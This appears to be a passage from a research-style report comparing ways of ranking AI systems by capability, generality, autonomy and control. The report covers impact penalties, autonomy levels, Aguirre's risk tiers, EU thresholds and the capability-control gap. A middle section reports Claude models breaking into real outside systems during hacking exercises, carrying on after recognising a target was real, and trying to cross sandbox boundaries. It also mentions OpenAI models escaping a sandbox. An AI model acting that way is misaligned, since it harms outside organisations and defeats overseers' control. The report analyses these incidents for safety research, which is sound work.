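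So how much usefulness a system loses by being narrow depends on the job. The loss is small when the work is stable and people can describe its limits in advance, as with reading one type of scan. It is much larger for a household assistant, which is useful because it can handle whatever comes up. Competition also makes it harder to keep systems narrow, since a developer that sells only narrow tools may lose customers to one that offers a single assistant for everything.

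#### Combining narrow tools

Narrow systems may be used together. Eric Drexler's 2019 report described how general abilities could come from a large collection of specialised AI services rather than a single all-purpose agent. He saw this as a potentially safer route, but a set of narrow systems can also do things that none of its members can. Suppose a harmful project needs three skills, and three tools each have one of them. Testing each tool alone would show that none could carry out the project, even though somebody with all three could.

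Until recently, an expert usually had to connect specialised tools, but a general model can now do some of this work. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, describes another benchmark, ABLE, that measures how well language models use protein-design tools. If models become good at this, the difficulty of using a specialised tool will no longer help prevent its misuse, and the tool could become more dangerous without changing.

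Burden and Hernández-Orallo anticipated part of this problem in 2020, writing that new affordances might extend the types of domain in which a system performs well. A language model with access to a calculator, a browser and a laboratory design program can perform a wider range of tasks than the same model without them. Developers can limit these connections for systems they run themselves, but have little control over how people use software they have released.

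One response is to assess tools by both what they do alone and what they contribute to a larger system. According to *BioTIER*, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND, already covers capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity. *From Turing to Tomorrow* discusses identifying the riskiest biological tools, requiring developers to assess them, and giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. It adds that society may also have to get better at coping with widespread access.

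Narrowness is most useful as a safety measure when the system's skill is fairly harmless and the developer controls what the system connects to. A program that reads X-rays on a hospital's own computers can meet both conditions, but a freely downloadable tool for designing dangerous biological material meets neither, however narrow it is.

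## When weak control is dangerous, and when strong control is

"Control" can mean a system's power over its surroundings, which people limit when they decide what it connects to. It can also mean how steadily the system behaves, or how far people can direct and stop it. Each kind of control affects risk differently, and each can be dangerous when it is strong as well as when it is weak.

### Steady agents

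Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that more agent control means less risk. They argue for this in their grid world, where risk is the chance of falling into a pit:

1. An agent's control score is higher when its movements are more predictable. The score covers only environments where the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. If the score rises, the agent must be wandering less in those environments.
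3. An agent that wanders less is less likely to leave its successful path.
4. It is therefore less likely to enter a pit.

Risk is an average over all environments, but the control score leaves out those where the agent is most likely to fall. If δ is 10%, the chance of falling is at most 10% in every environment the score includes, so steadier behaviour can't lower it much there. Most of the risk may lie in the excluded environments, which the argument doesn't cover.

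Suppose one agent always walks straight towards the goal and can't see pits, while another wanders and sometimes goes round them. The straight path is clear in half of the environments and has a pit in the other half.

| | Chance of falling when the path is clear | Chance of falling when it has a pit | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Erratic agent | 1% | 30% | 15.5% |

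If both agents reach the goal at least 90% of the time when the path is clear, only the environments with a clear path count towards their control scores. The steady agent then has a higher control score than the other agent and more than three times its risk.

An agent's score can rise because the agent has got worse. For example, an agent that scores 2 bits in easy environments and 1 bit in equally common hard ones averages 1.5 bits. If it starts falling into more pits in the hard environments, so that its success rate there drops from 95% to 80%, those environments no longer count towards the average and its score rises to 2 bits.

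Counting every environment wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit is very predictable and so gets a high control score. On a 16-cell grid, an agent that falls into a pit on its first move and spends 19 of its 20 steps there scores about 3.7 bits out of a possible 4.

The steady agent is riskier than the erratic one without testing, but testing makes it safer because its failures are easier to find. If a tester runs each agent once in every environment and then keeps it out of those where it fell, the steady agent never falls again, though it can now work in only half of the environments. The erratic agent still has a risk of about 13%, because a single run misses most of the places where it sometimes falls.

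Burden and Hernández-Orallo's claim also depends on the agent's goals matching people's safety standards. If the goals are harmful, people may be better off with an erratic agent, because some of its attempts will fail.

### Power over surroundings

Giving a system more control over its environment makes worse outcomes possible, even if the system behaves as it did before. A program that can read a bank account can leak the balance, and one that can also make payments can empty the account. Too little control can also be dangerous. A program that detects a gas leak but can't close the valve has to wait for someone to read its message.

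Burden and Hernández-Orallo also worry that a system with too much power will reduce the freedom of others around it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured this in small grid worlds with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. The assistant's reward is the user's "empowerment", meaning how much the user's actions influence what happens next.

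Empowerment is measured in bits. If a bystander is equally likely to choose any of four moves, and each leads to a different place, the bystander has 2 bits. If the assistant then leaves a box in the way, so that two of the moves lead to one place and the other two lead to another, the bystander has 1 bit left.

Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. It had no incentive either to hinder the bystander or to avoid doing so. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. More capable assistants didn't always do more of this damage, and the result depended heavily on the objective they had learned.

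We can learn little about real offices from the percentages, because the simulated bystanders never adapt or complain. The mechanism is plausible, though. An assistant that does just what its user wants can still leave other people with less control over their own affairs.

### Penalties for impact

One response is to train systems to change as little as possible while they do their jobs. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the objective

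U = u − μR

where u measures how well it does its job, R measures how much it changes the world, and μ sets how much the changes matter. They hoped this would make even a badly chosen goal fairly safe. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would make a few more of them and leave the rest of the world alone.

To calculate R, they compare the world with the AI switched on to one where it was never switched on. This is difficult because everything an AI does rearranges some atoms. They therefore suggest tracking millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They reason that an AI could hardly take over the world without changing many of them.

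Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) developed a more concrete penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It is heaviest for changes the agent can't undo. In its simplest form, the penalty is the share of possible situations the agent has put out of reach. Two vases that can each be whole or broken make four possible situations. Breaking one vase leaves two of the four situations within reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. An older measure gave the maximum penalty for the first broken vase, so it gave the agent no reason to spare the second.

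The penalty shouldn't prevent every irreversible change, because some useful tasks require one, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Suppose that breaking a vase or some eggs has an impact of 0.5, that the agent loses 1 point of reward by walking round the vase, and that it earns 50 points for making the omelette. The penalty is the impact multiplied by a number, β, which the designer chooses. If β is below 2, the agent walks through the vase, and if β is above 100, it won't cook. With any value in between, it avoids the vase and makes the omelette. But if the omelette earned only 0.8 points, no value would achieve both, because β would have to be above 2 to save the vase and below 1.6 to get the omelette.

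The designer also has to choose a world to compare with, and each of the obvious choices can lead to odd behaviour.

| Comparison | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that other people want | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry diner can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back |
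| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to clean up after itself | It goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

Krakovna and colleagues favour skipping only the latest action, which avoided the first two problems in their toy worlds. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss the open door and add that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing.

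The main weakness of impact penalties is that they depend on the size of a change, which doesn't determine how bad it is. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Given a choice between releasing a small amount of toxic waste and a large amount of harmless oxygen, it would release the toxic waste. Raising the penalty until the AI prefers to release no waste would shut down the plant.

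In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review a more extreme case, in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. A sensible measure therefore has to give more weight to the things people care about, but impact penalties were appealing because designers wouldn't need to specify human values in detail.

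#### Rules and reversible tools

Some newer methods for language model agents avoid this problem by penalising specific actions. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for finishing a task and separately penalises it for breaking rules that a program can check, such as reading a record before changing it or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simple administration and customer service tasks, agents trained this way almost never broke the rules and still did the tasks well. In a harder test, the penalty cut harmful actions to roughly a sixth, but the small model used there rarely completed a task with or without it. Someone also has to think of each rule beforehand, so the method suits known hazards better than the unforeseen side effects of very capable systems.

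Developers can also change the tools instead of the agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) considers what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working, and sorts the agent's actions into four classes:

- actions that change nothing, such as reading a file
- actions with an exact inverse, such as renaming a file
- actions that the agent can only make up for at some cost, such as placing an order with a cancellation fee
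- actions that nothing can make up for, such as sending out a confidential document

(This report added the examples.) If 95% of the actions in a task are in the first two classes, a run of 200 actions will on average contain at least 10 that the agent can't undo without some loss. *Revisable by Design* argues that a better model can't reduce these losses, and that only better tools or workflows can, for instance by leaving irreversible steps until last. That is true once the agent has acted, but a better model might have taken fewer of these actions. *POLAR* (2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree and scores each action before the agent takes it.

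Reversibility is also important for human control, because a stop button is much less useful if the damage is already permanent.

### Levels of autonomy

How much control people have over a system depends partly on how much it decides for itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
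|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several set paths to take | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Only the initial request |

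Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises as users hand over more control. An agent's errors can build up over many steps, and individually safe actions can combine into a harmful one. If it has the same access as its user, it can delete files or spend money without setting off any warning, and so can a criminal who hijacks it. At the first four levels, developers choose which code the agent can run, so they can block particular actions, such as contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may do things they never thought of blocking. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should stop at semi-autonomous systems, which leave people with some control. (All four of them worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into the following year.)

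They base this on how companies, researchers and journalists describe agents. They didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so the link between autonomy and risk is a reasoned expectation. They also find that autonomy has benefits, such as more help for users and greater efficiency when the system is accurate.

In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument against letting one computer start a war. But people could catch the error because they had other systems to check, and someone with only the faulty screen would have been much less able to do so.

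#### Replies to the case against full autonomy

**It is unclear which systems the argument covers.** Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels classes an agent as fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code, but elsewhere they describe such systems as able to do this "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant that runs its own programs inside a sealed sandbox fits the first description but not the second. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also oppose full autonomy, but they mean AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Two people could therefore support the same ban but disagree about whether it applies to products already on sale.

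**Developers can choose a level of autonomy to suit the job.** *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make even a very capable agent wait for approval. It also proposes certificates that state how autonomously an agent may operate. Limiting autonomy in this way is more flexible than a ban. The coding assistant could still write code, as long as a person approved anything risky. This only works if the agent stays within its assigned level.

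**Human approval can be an empty formality.** An agent that acts every 30 seconds for 34 hours takes about 4,000 actions. Spending 20 seconds on each approval would take almost 23 hours, and most people would stop reading long before that. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy on one scale. So even a system with little autonomy may be under weak human control if the person in charge accepts whatever it produces.

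**Full autonomy might have large benefits.** Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the view that strong AI could counterbalance human errors and irrationality, and the hope that AGI will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that people should keep some control even over AGI. That seems reasonable for decisions that can wait for a person, but less convincing for a car that has to brake within a second. For the car, the useful human decisions are about when and where it may drive.

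Strong human control can also be dangerous, because the person in control may want to do harm. A perfectly obedient system would help a criminal as readily as anyone else. When developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, they deliberately weaken the user's control to protect other people.

### Which control failed in the Claude break-ins

Anthropic has published enough detail about the four break-ins by its models to examine what kind of control failed. All four happened in hacking exercises built by one outside partner, with internet access left open by mistake.

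| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised that the company was real and carried on every time |
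| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Eventually realised that it was real and stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the Opus 4.6 case came to light, called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had received false information about their surroundings. In September, Anthropic changed its view, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now describes two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying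 to solve the task even when this could do harm.

**Environmental control.** Claude used an open connection that nobody meant to give it, whereas OpenAI's models had to exploit an unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. In the Opus 4.6 case, a working way to quit might have prevented the break-in, so the model may have had too little power in that respect.

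Anthropic's staff could stop the exercises, and they stopped them all on 23 July, the day they found the first signs of trouble. But nobody had noticed the break-ins while they were happening, so being able to stop the exercises didn't help. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed either. Anthropic has since built monitors that can block actions as they happen, and in its tests they reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A separate monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worries Anthropic most.

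Weak agent control, in the sense of erratic behaviour, explains little of the harm. Mythos 5 pursued the same goal through a long series of obstacles, and Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs. Both were consistent, like an agent that walks into a pit every time. But Burden and Hernández-Orallo's claim depends on the agent's goals matching people's safety standards, and the models did not meet that condition. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they did, but the models gave too little weight to the harm they might cause.

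Anthropic also restarted the models from various points in the records and changed what they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had seemed the best behaved because it stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns. It may have stopped in the actual incident only by luck, in which case its erratic behaviour limited the damage.

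Better isolation wouldn't have prevented every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

A choice Anthropic made during training may be part of the explanation. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave one version tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded it only for accepting the obstacle rather than trying to get around it. The other version didn't get these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In later simulations of ordinary software work, Mythos 5 tried to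 cross the boundary of its sandbox about 60% of the time, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did.

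## How combinations of the three are used to rank systems by danger

The Claude break-ins required both skill and an open internet connection. Many harms depend on combinations like this, so researchers have tried to rank AI systems by several properties at once. Lawmakers and companies more often choose one measurable property and use it as a proxy for the rest.

### How the three affect one another

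Power over its surroundings can make a system more capable, and a capable, general system can in turn use its skill to gain more power. Burden and Hernández-Orallo connect gaining power in this way to the idea of an AI "breakout", in which a system takes control of its surroundings and uses them in ways its designers would not accept.

The danger of such a loop depends on how much each round adds. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system gains one unit of access and that every unit helps it obtain another g units. If g is below 1, the total is

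1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The system ends up with two units of access when g is 0.5, ten when g is 0.9, and twenty when g is 0.95. If g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop, such as a person who notices, stops it. A small improvement in skill could therefore matter much more for one system than for another.

Nobody knows what g is for real systems, or whether it stays the same from one round to the next. Burden and Hernández-Orallo say the strength of these effects is unclear, and they ask other researchers to measure some of them, such as the correlation between capability and agent control. They expect the two to rise together in many cases. If so, more capable agents are often steadier too, and a ranking that adds danger for capability should perhaps subtract some for steadiness.

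Specialising in one domain can leave a system with less computing power for others, but whether it does depends on the total available. A developer with 100 units of computing power could give ten domains 10 units each, or give chemistry 55 and the other nine domains 5 each. With 200 units, it could give chemistry 110 and the others 10 each, so chemistry would improve and the other domains would still get as much as in the original even split.

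Before discussing the complications, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) give a rough ranking in which risk seems intuitively higher when capability and generality are high and control is low. Later schemes kept capability and generality but mostly replaced control with autonomy.

### *Levels of AGI*

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, an influential early scheme that grades AI performance against skilled adults. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" general system matches the 50th percentile on most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. General systems of about 2024 got no higher than the lowest grade, "emerging".

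The scheme also labels each system narrow or general, so the Go program AlphaGo is a "virtuoso narrow AI". Autonomy has its own levels because it concerns how people and the system work together. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this separation at least clarifies autonomy's role, which many definitions of AGI leave vague.

These levels measure progress better than they measure danger. AlphaGo has a higher performance grade than the chatbots of 2024, but it could only play Go, while the chatbots could help with fraud.

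The grades for general systems can also hide large gaps. A system could reach the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and the 10th on the rest. If 60% counts as "most", it would be graded a virtuoso despite doing badly on 40% of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as a choice between narrow and general, and propose five levels based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

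### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) ranks systems more directly by danger. He draws three overlapping circles for high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and places AGI where all three meet. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to capability. He argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that a machine with the same combination could replace people altogether. He wants governments to prevent smarter-than-human systems of this kind and to encourage "Tool AI", which stays outside the central overlap.

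An appendix explains what counts as strong in each property:

| Property | A system is strong if | Examples | Not examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people could easily make it able to | Driverless cars, robots, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, driverless cars, image generators |
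| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

(MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that taught itself several board games and dozens of video games.)

Aguirre then assigns each system a risk tier by counting its strong properties. The higher tiers require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

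| Tier | Systems | Requirements for training | Requirements for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
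| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and features such as a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above a limit on computing power | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

The limit for RT-4 is 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ operations per second in use.

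Each of the three properties can be strong or weak, which gives eight combinations. Counting the strong properties groups these into four tiers. RT-1, the tier for systems with exactly one strong property, includes GPT-4 (generality), AlphaFold (intelligence) and an ordinary robot mower (autonomy).

Aguirre also proposes strict liability to discourage developers from building systems with all three properties. Developers would have to pay for any harm such a system caused, even if they had been careful. They would face only the usual liability for fault if they showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive, proved that it was safe, or used much less computing power.

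Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. But less than 18 months later, the Claude models in the break-ins worked for hours without anyone intervening.

#### The mower and the car

An international agenda for AI safety research uses the same three circles. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries contributed to it in July 2026. It describes a robotic lawnmower as highly autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, and therefore easy to control. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but the agenda rates its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it could only drive.

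This car gets stricter treatment under the tiers because it is strong in two properties. That puts it in RT-2, so it would need audits. These judgements are compatible, because a car can be very unlikely to escape human control and still drive into a construction zone, as Waymo's did.

The agenda also groups safety methods by which of the three properties they reduce. Removing a model's dangerous knowledge reduces its generality, and using a less intelligent model for a simple job reduces intelligence. Sandboxing is meant to reduce autonomy, but an agent in a sandbox may still work all night without asking anyone. The sandbox mainly limits the agent's power over its surroundings, which the agenda doesn't treat as a separate property.

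### Thresholds in law and company policy

Laws need a test that developers can apply without arguing over the meaning of "general". The EU's AI Act bases its test on training computation, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take almost 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take about a month.

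The training computation figure is used as a proxy for capability, which is used as a proxy for risk. Its main advantage is that developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Aguirre's limit for RT-4 works the same way but is 100 times as high.

Each substitution can fail. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 4 × 10²³, far below the threshold. A developer can also use a large model's answers to train a small one with little computation. Aguirre would account for this by counting the large model's training computation as part of the small one's. Even an accurate measure of capability wouldn't show what a model is connected to or how it tends to behave.

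Under EU rules, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of models with systemic risk to consider capabilities, propensities and affordances. All three contributed to the Claude break-ins, where the capability was skill at hacking, the propensity was recklessness and the affordance was the open connection.

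#### One company's threshold

AI companies also set thresholds for particular dangers. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic released the model in September with expanded biological safeguards.

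No single score determines whether a model has crossed the higher threshold, CB-2. MCNAIR describes CB-2 as the point where a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs for a new weapon. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence, found that this conclusion depended mostly on people testing the model by hand. The model had failed to give them good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Anthropic later found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses.

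Human testers can notice poor judgement that an automated test would miss, but they work slowly, and other testers might reach a different conclusion. Thresholds can also change. In August 2026, Anthropic updated its definition of the danger from new weapons and its threshold for the automation of AI research, so two models on the same side of a threshold may have been judged against different versions of it.

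A capability threshold also can't distinguish between models that have similar skills but different propensities. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in public use, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and was the most willing to help with legitimate security work. Neither result affects whether it has reached CB-2.

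This threshold has one advantage over counting strong properties because it is defined by a specific harm. A model could be strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence but not help much with biology, while a model with little autonomy could still help someone make a weapon.

### Capability minus control

Another approach is to compare what AI can do with what people can prevent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, write this "capability–control gap" as

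G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt what those systems do. A program that plays Go perfectly has plenty of capability, but hardly any of it is consequential, because it has so little effect outside the game.

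Sienicki and Sienicki warn that subtracting control from capability is only shorthand. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and scoring both from 0 to 1 wouldn't put them on the same scale. If a model scores 0.6 for capability and its safeguards score 0.5 for control, the gap appears to be 0.1. An equally reasonable scoring system might give the same safeguards 0.7, making the gap −0.1.

Subtracting control from capability makes sense only if capability is expressed as the demand it puts on a particular safeguard. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour that need checking, and its monitors can check 1,200. The gap is −200, so the monitors have spare capacity. If a new version takes 1,500 such actions and the company expands its monitoring to 1,600, the gap rises to −100, but the monitors can still check everything. Another company's agent takes 1,000 such actions an hour, and its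 monitors can check only 700. That gap could stay at 300 for years, with 300 actions going unchecked every hour.

These invented cases illustrate two warnings from Sienicki and Sienicki, that control can be adequate while the gap widens and inadequate while it holds steady. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against adding together the gaps for different safeguards. If 100 payments and 100 emails need checking each hour, and people can check 50 payments and 200 emails, the gaps are 50 and −100. The total of −50 looks safe, even though half of the payments go out unchecked.

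If a company gives an agent new tools every four weeks but needs ten weeks to test their effects, its safety assessment will always describe an older version of the system. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this isn't necessarily dangerous, because existing limits may cover the new tools, or the company may keep the tools switched off until testing is finished.

The gap is therefore more useful as a set of questions than as a score. The questions cover safeguards, which a count of strong properties leaves out. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for an autonomous system to cause an existential disaster include access, persistence and weak safeguards, as well as capability, autonomy and strategic competence. They don't apply this list to every disaster, because other disasters need other conditions. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

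### Four systems compared

The table applies three of the schemes to four systems. Aguirre doesn't classify these four himself, so their tiers are based on his definitions and examples. The entries for the capability–control gap are judgements, since nobody can calculate the gap.

| System | Aguirre's tier | *Levels of AGI* | Capability–control gap | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot mower | RT-1 (autonomy) | Narrow, with low performance | Small if it has a working stop button | A serious injury or death |
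| Superhuman game player, such as MuZero | RT-2 (generality and intelligence) | Superhuman narrow | Very small | Almost none |
| Narrow biological design tool that anyone can download | RT-1 (intelligence) | Superhuman narrow, if it outperforms every human designer | Potentially large, because nobody can limit its use | Many deaths, if somebody misuses it successfully |
| General agent with wide permissions | RT-3 (all three) | General, at a level that depends on the tasks | Large unless safeguards keep up | Major cyberattacks, sabotage or loss of control |

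The general agent can rank as the most advanced or most worrying of the four systems under all three schemes. The EU's presumption would also apply to the agent's model if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but not to the other three systems, because they aren't general-purpose models.

The clearest mistake, in the middle of the table, is that a game-playing program lands in a higher tier than a tool that might help someone design a dangerous virus. The program's developer would have to register it and pay for independent audits, while the tool would share a tier with the mower. *Levels of AGI* may give the program and the tool the same label. Both schemes measure how skilled a system is, regardless of what the skill is for.

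The result also depends on which game-playing system is in the table. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, would be in RT-1. MuZero is one tier higher because it can learn more games, although the extra games add almost no danger.

Although the biological tool is in RT-1, regulators could still demand a safety case after considering its risk and use. They would then be relying on their own judgement about biology rather than on the tier. The tool's developer could also avoid strict liability by claiming that the tool was narrow, whereas the developer of a general agent would have to pay even for accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

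The tiers don't account for an agent's permissions. Suppose two companies use the same agent to pay bills, and one lets it spend up to $100 a day while the other lets it spend up to $10 million. The second company's agent could lose 100,000 times as much in a day, but its autonomy, generality and intelligence are the same, so both versions are in RT-3. A regulator who looked only at the tier would have no reason to inspect the second company before the first.

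**Weak systems.** RT-0 has no requirements, even though a system can be dangerous because it is weak. A poor face matcher is narrow, performs worse than a human expert and only suggests a name, so it could be weak in all three properties. A suggestion like that contributed to Angela Lipps's five months in custody. Making the matcher as good as a human expert would move it up to RT-1, even though fewer innocent people would probably go to jail.

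Counting properties also treats every pair as equally dangerous. RT-2 contains the excellent self-driving car and MuZero, but it would also contain an autonomous, general agent that performs below expert level. Such an agent could send millions of scam messages or delete its user's files, and it might do more damage than either of the others. A small improvement, from slightly below expert level to slightly above, could then move it to RT-3 even though the danger would hardly have changed.

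### What the rankings are for

Defenders can reply that these schemes are mainly about loss of control, so it is unfair to test them on every kind of harm. A system that lacks autonomy relies on people to act. One that lacks generality can't deal with obstacles outside its field, and people can usually outwit one that lacks intelligence. On this view, the table gets the important comparison right, because only the general agent could plausibly resist the people in charge of it.

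In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre expects that even outside the overlap, systems strong in two of the three properties will need major efforts to manage. He counts AlphaGo among the least problematic systems because it is narrow and easy to control. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can kill somebody but has no plans of its own, and AGI to a pet tiger.

The chapter deals with misuse separately. Today, somebody who wants a new chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists, pay them and persuade them to break the law. Aguirre worries that AI could give a great many people the same skill, with complete loyalty. Because users can remove the safeguards from systems they download, he recommends strict limits on what developers may release, like those on details of nuclear technology. Under such limits, the biological tool might never become public, whatever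 its tier.

This defence works well for the three circles but less well for the tiers. They are called risk tiers, and RT-2 and RT-3 require developers to limit the risk of "major harm", which surely includes harm from misuse. If the tiers cover only loss of control, regulators need another ranking for misuse and perhaps a third for ordinary failures. Audits of MuZero would also be hard to justify, since a game player is no more likely than a biological tool to escape control.

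It is also uncertain whether loss of control requires all three properties. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no consensus on which combinations of capabilities would be enough, and noted that the answer would depend on the safeguards and the setting. Computer worms have spread beyond their creators' control since the 1980s with almost no generality or intelligence. But people eventually contained them, whereas Aguirre is worried about systems that people couldn't contain.

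The 2026 break-ins fit his account fairly well. The models were general and skilled at hacking, and the Claude models worked alone for many hours. But there are only a handful of cases, all from tests of hacking skill, and people regained control each time.

A ranking for loss of control also has to account for how the properties affect one another. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some capabilities can produce others. For example, a system that is good at AI development might improve itself or build a more capable successor. People can also add a missing property. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can give an agent more autonomy without changing its model or tools.

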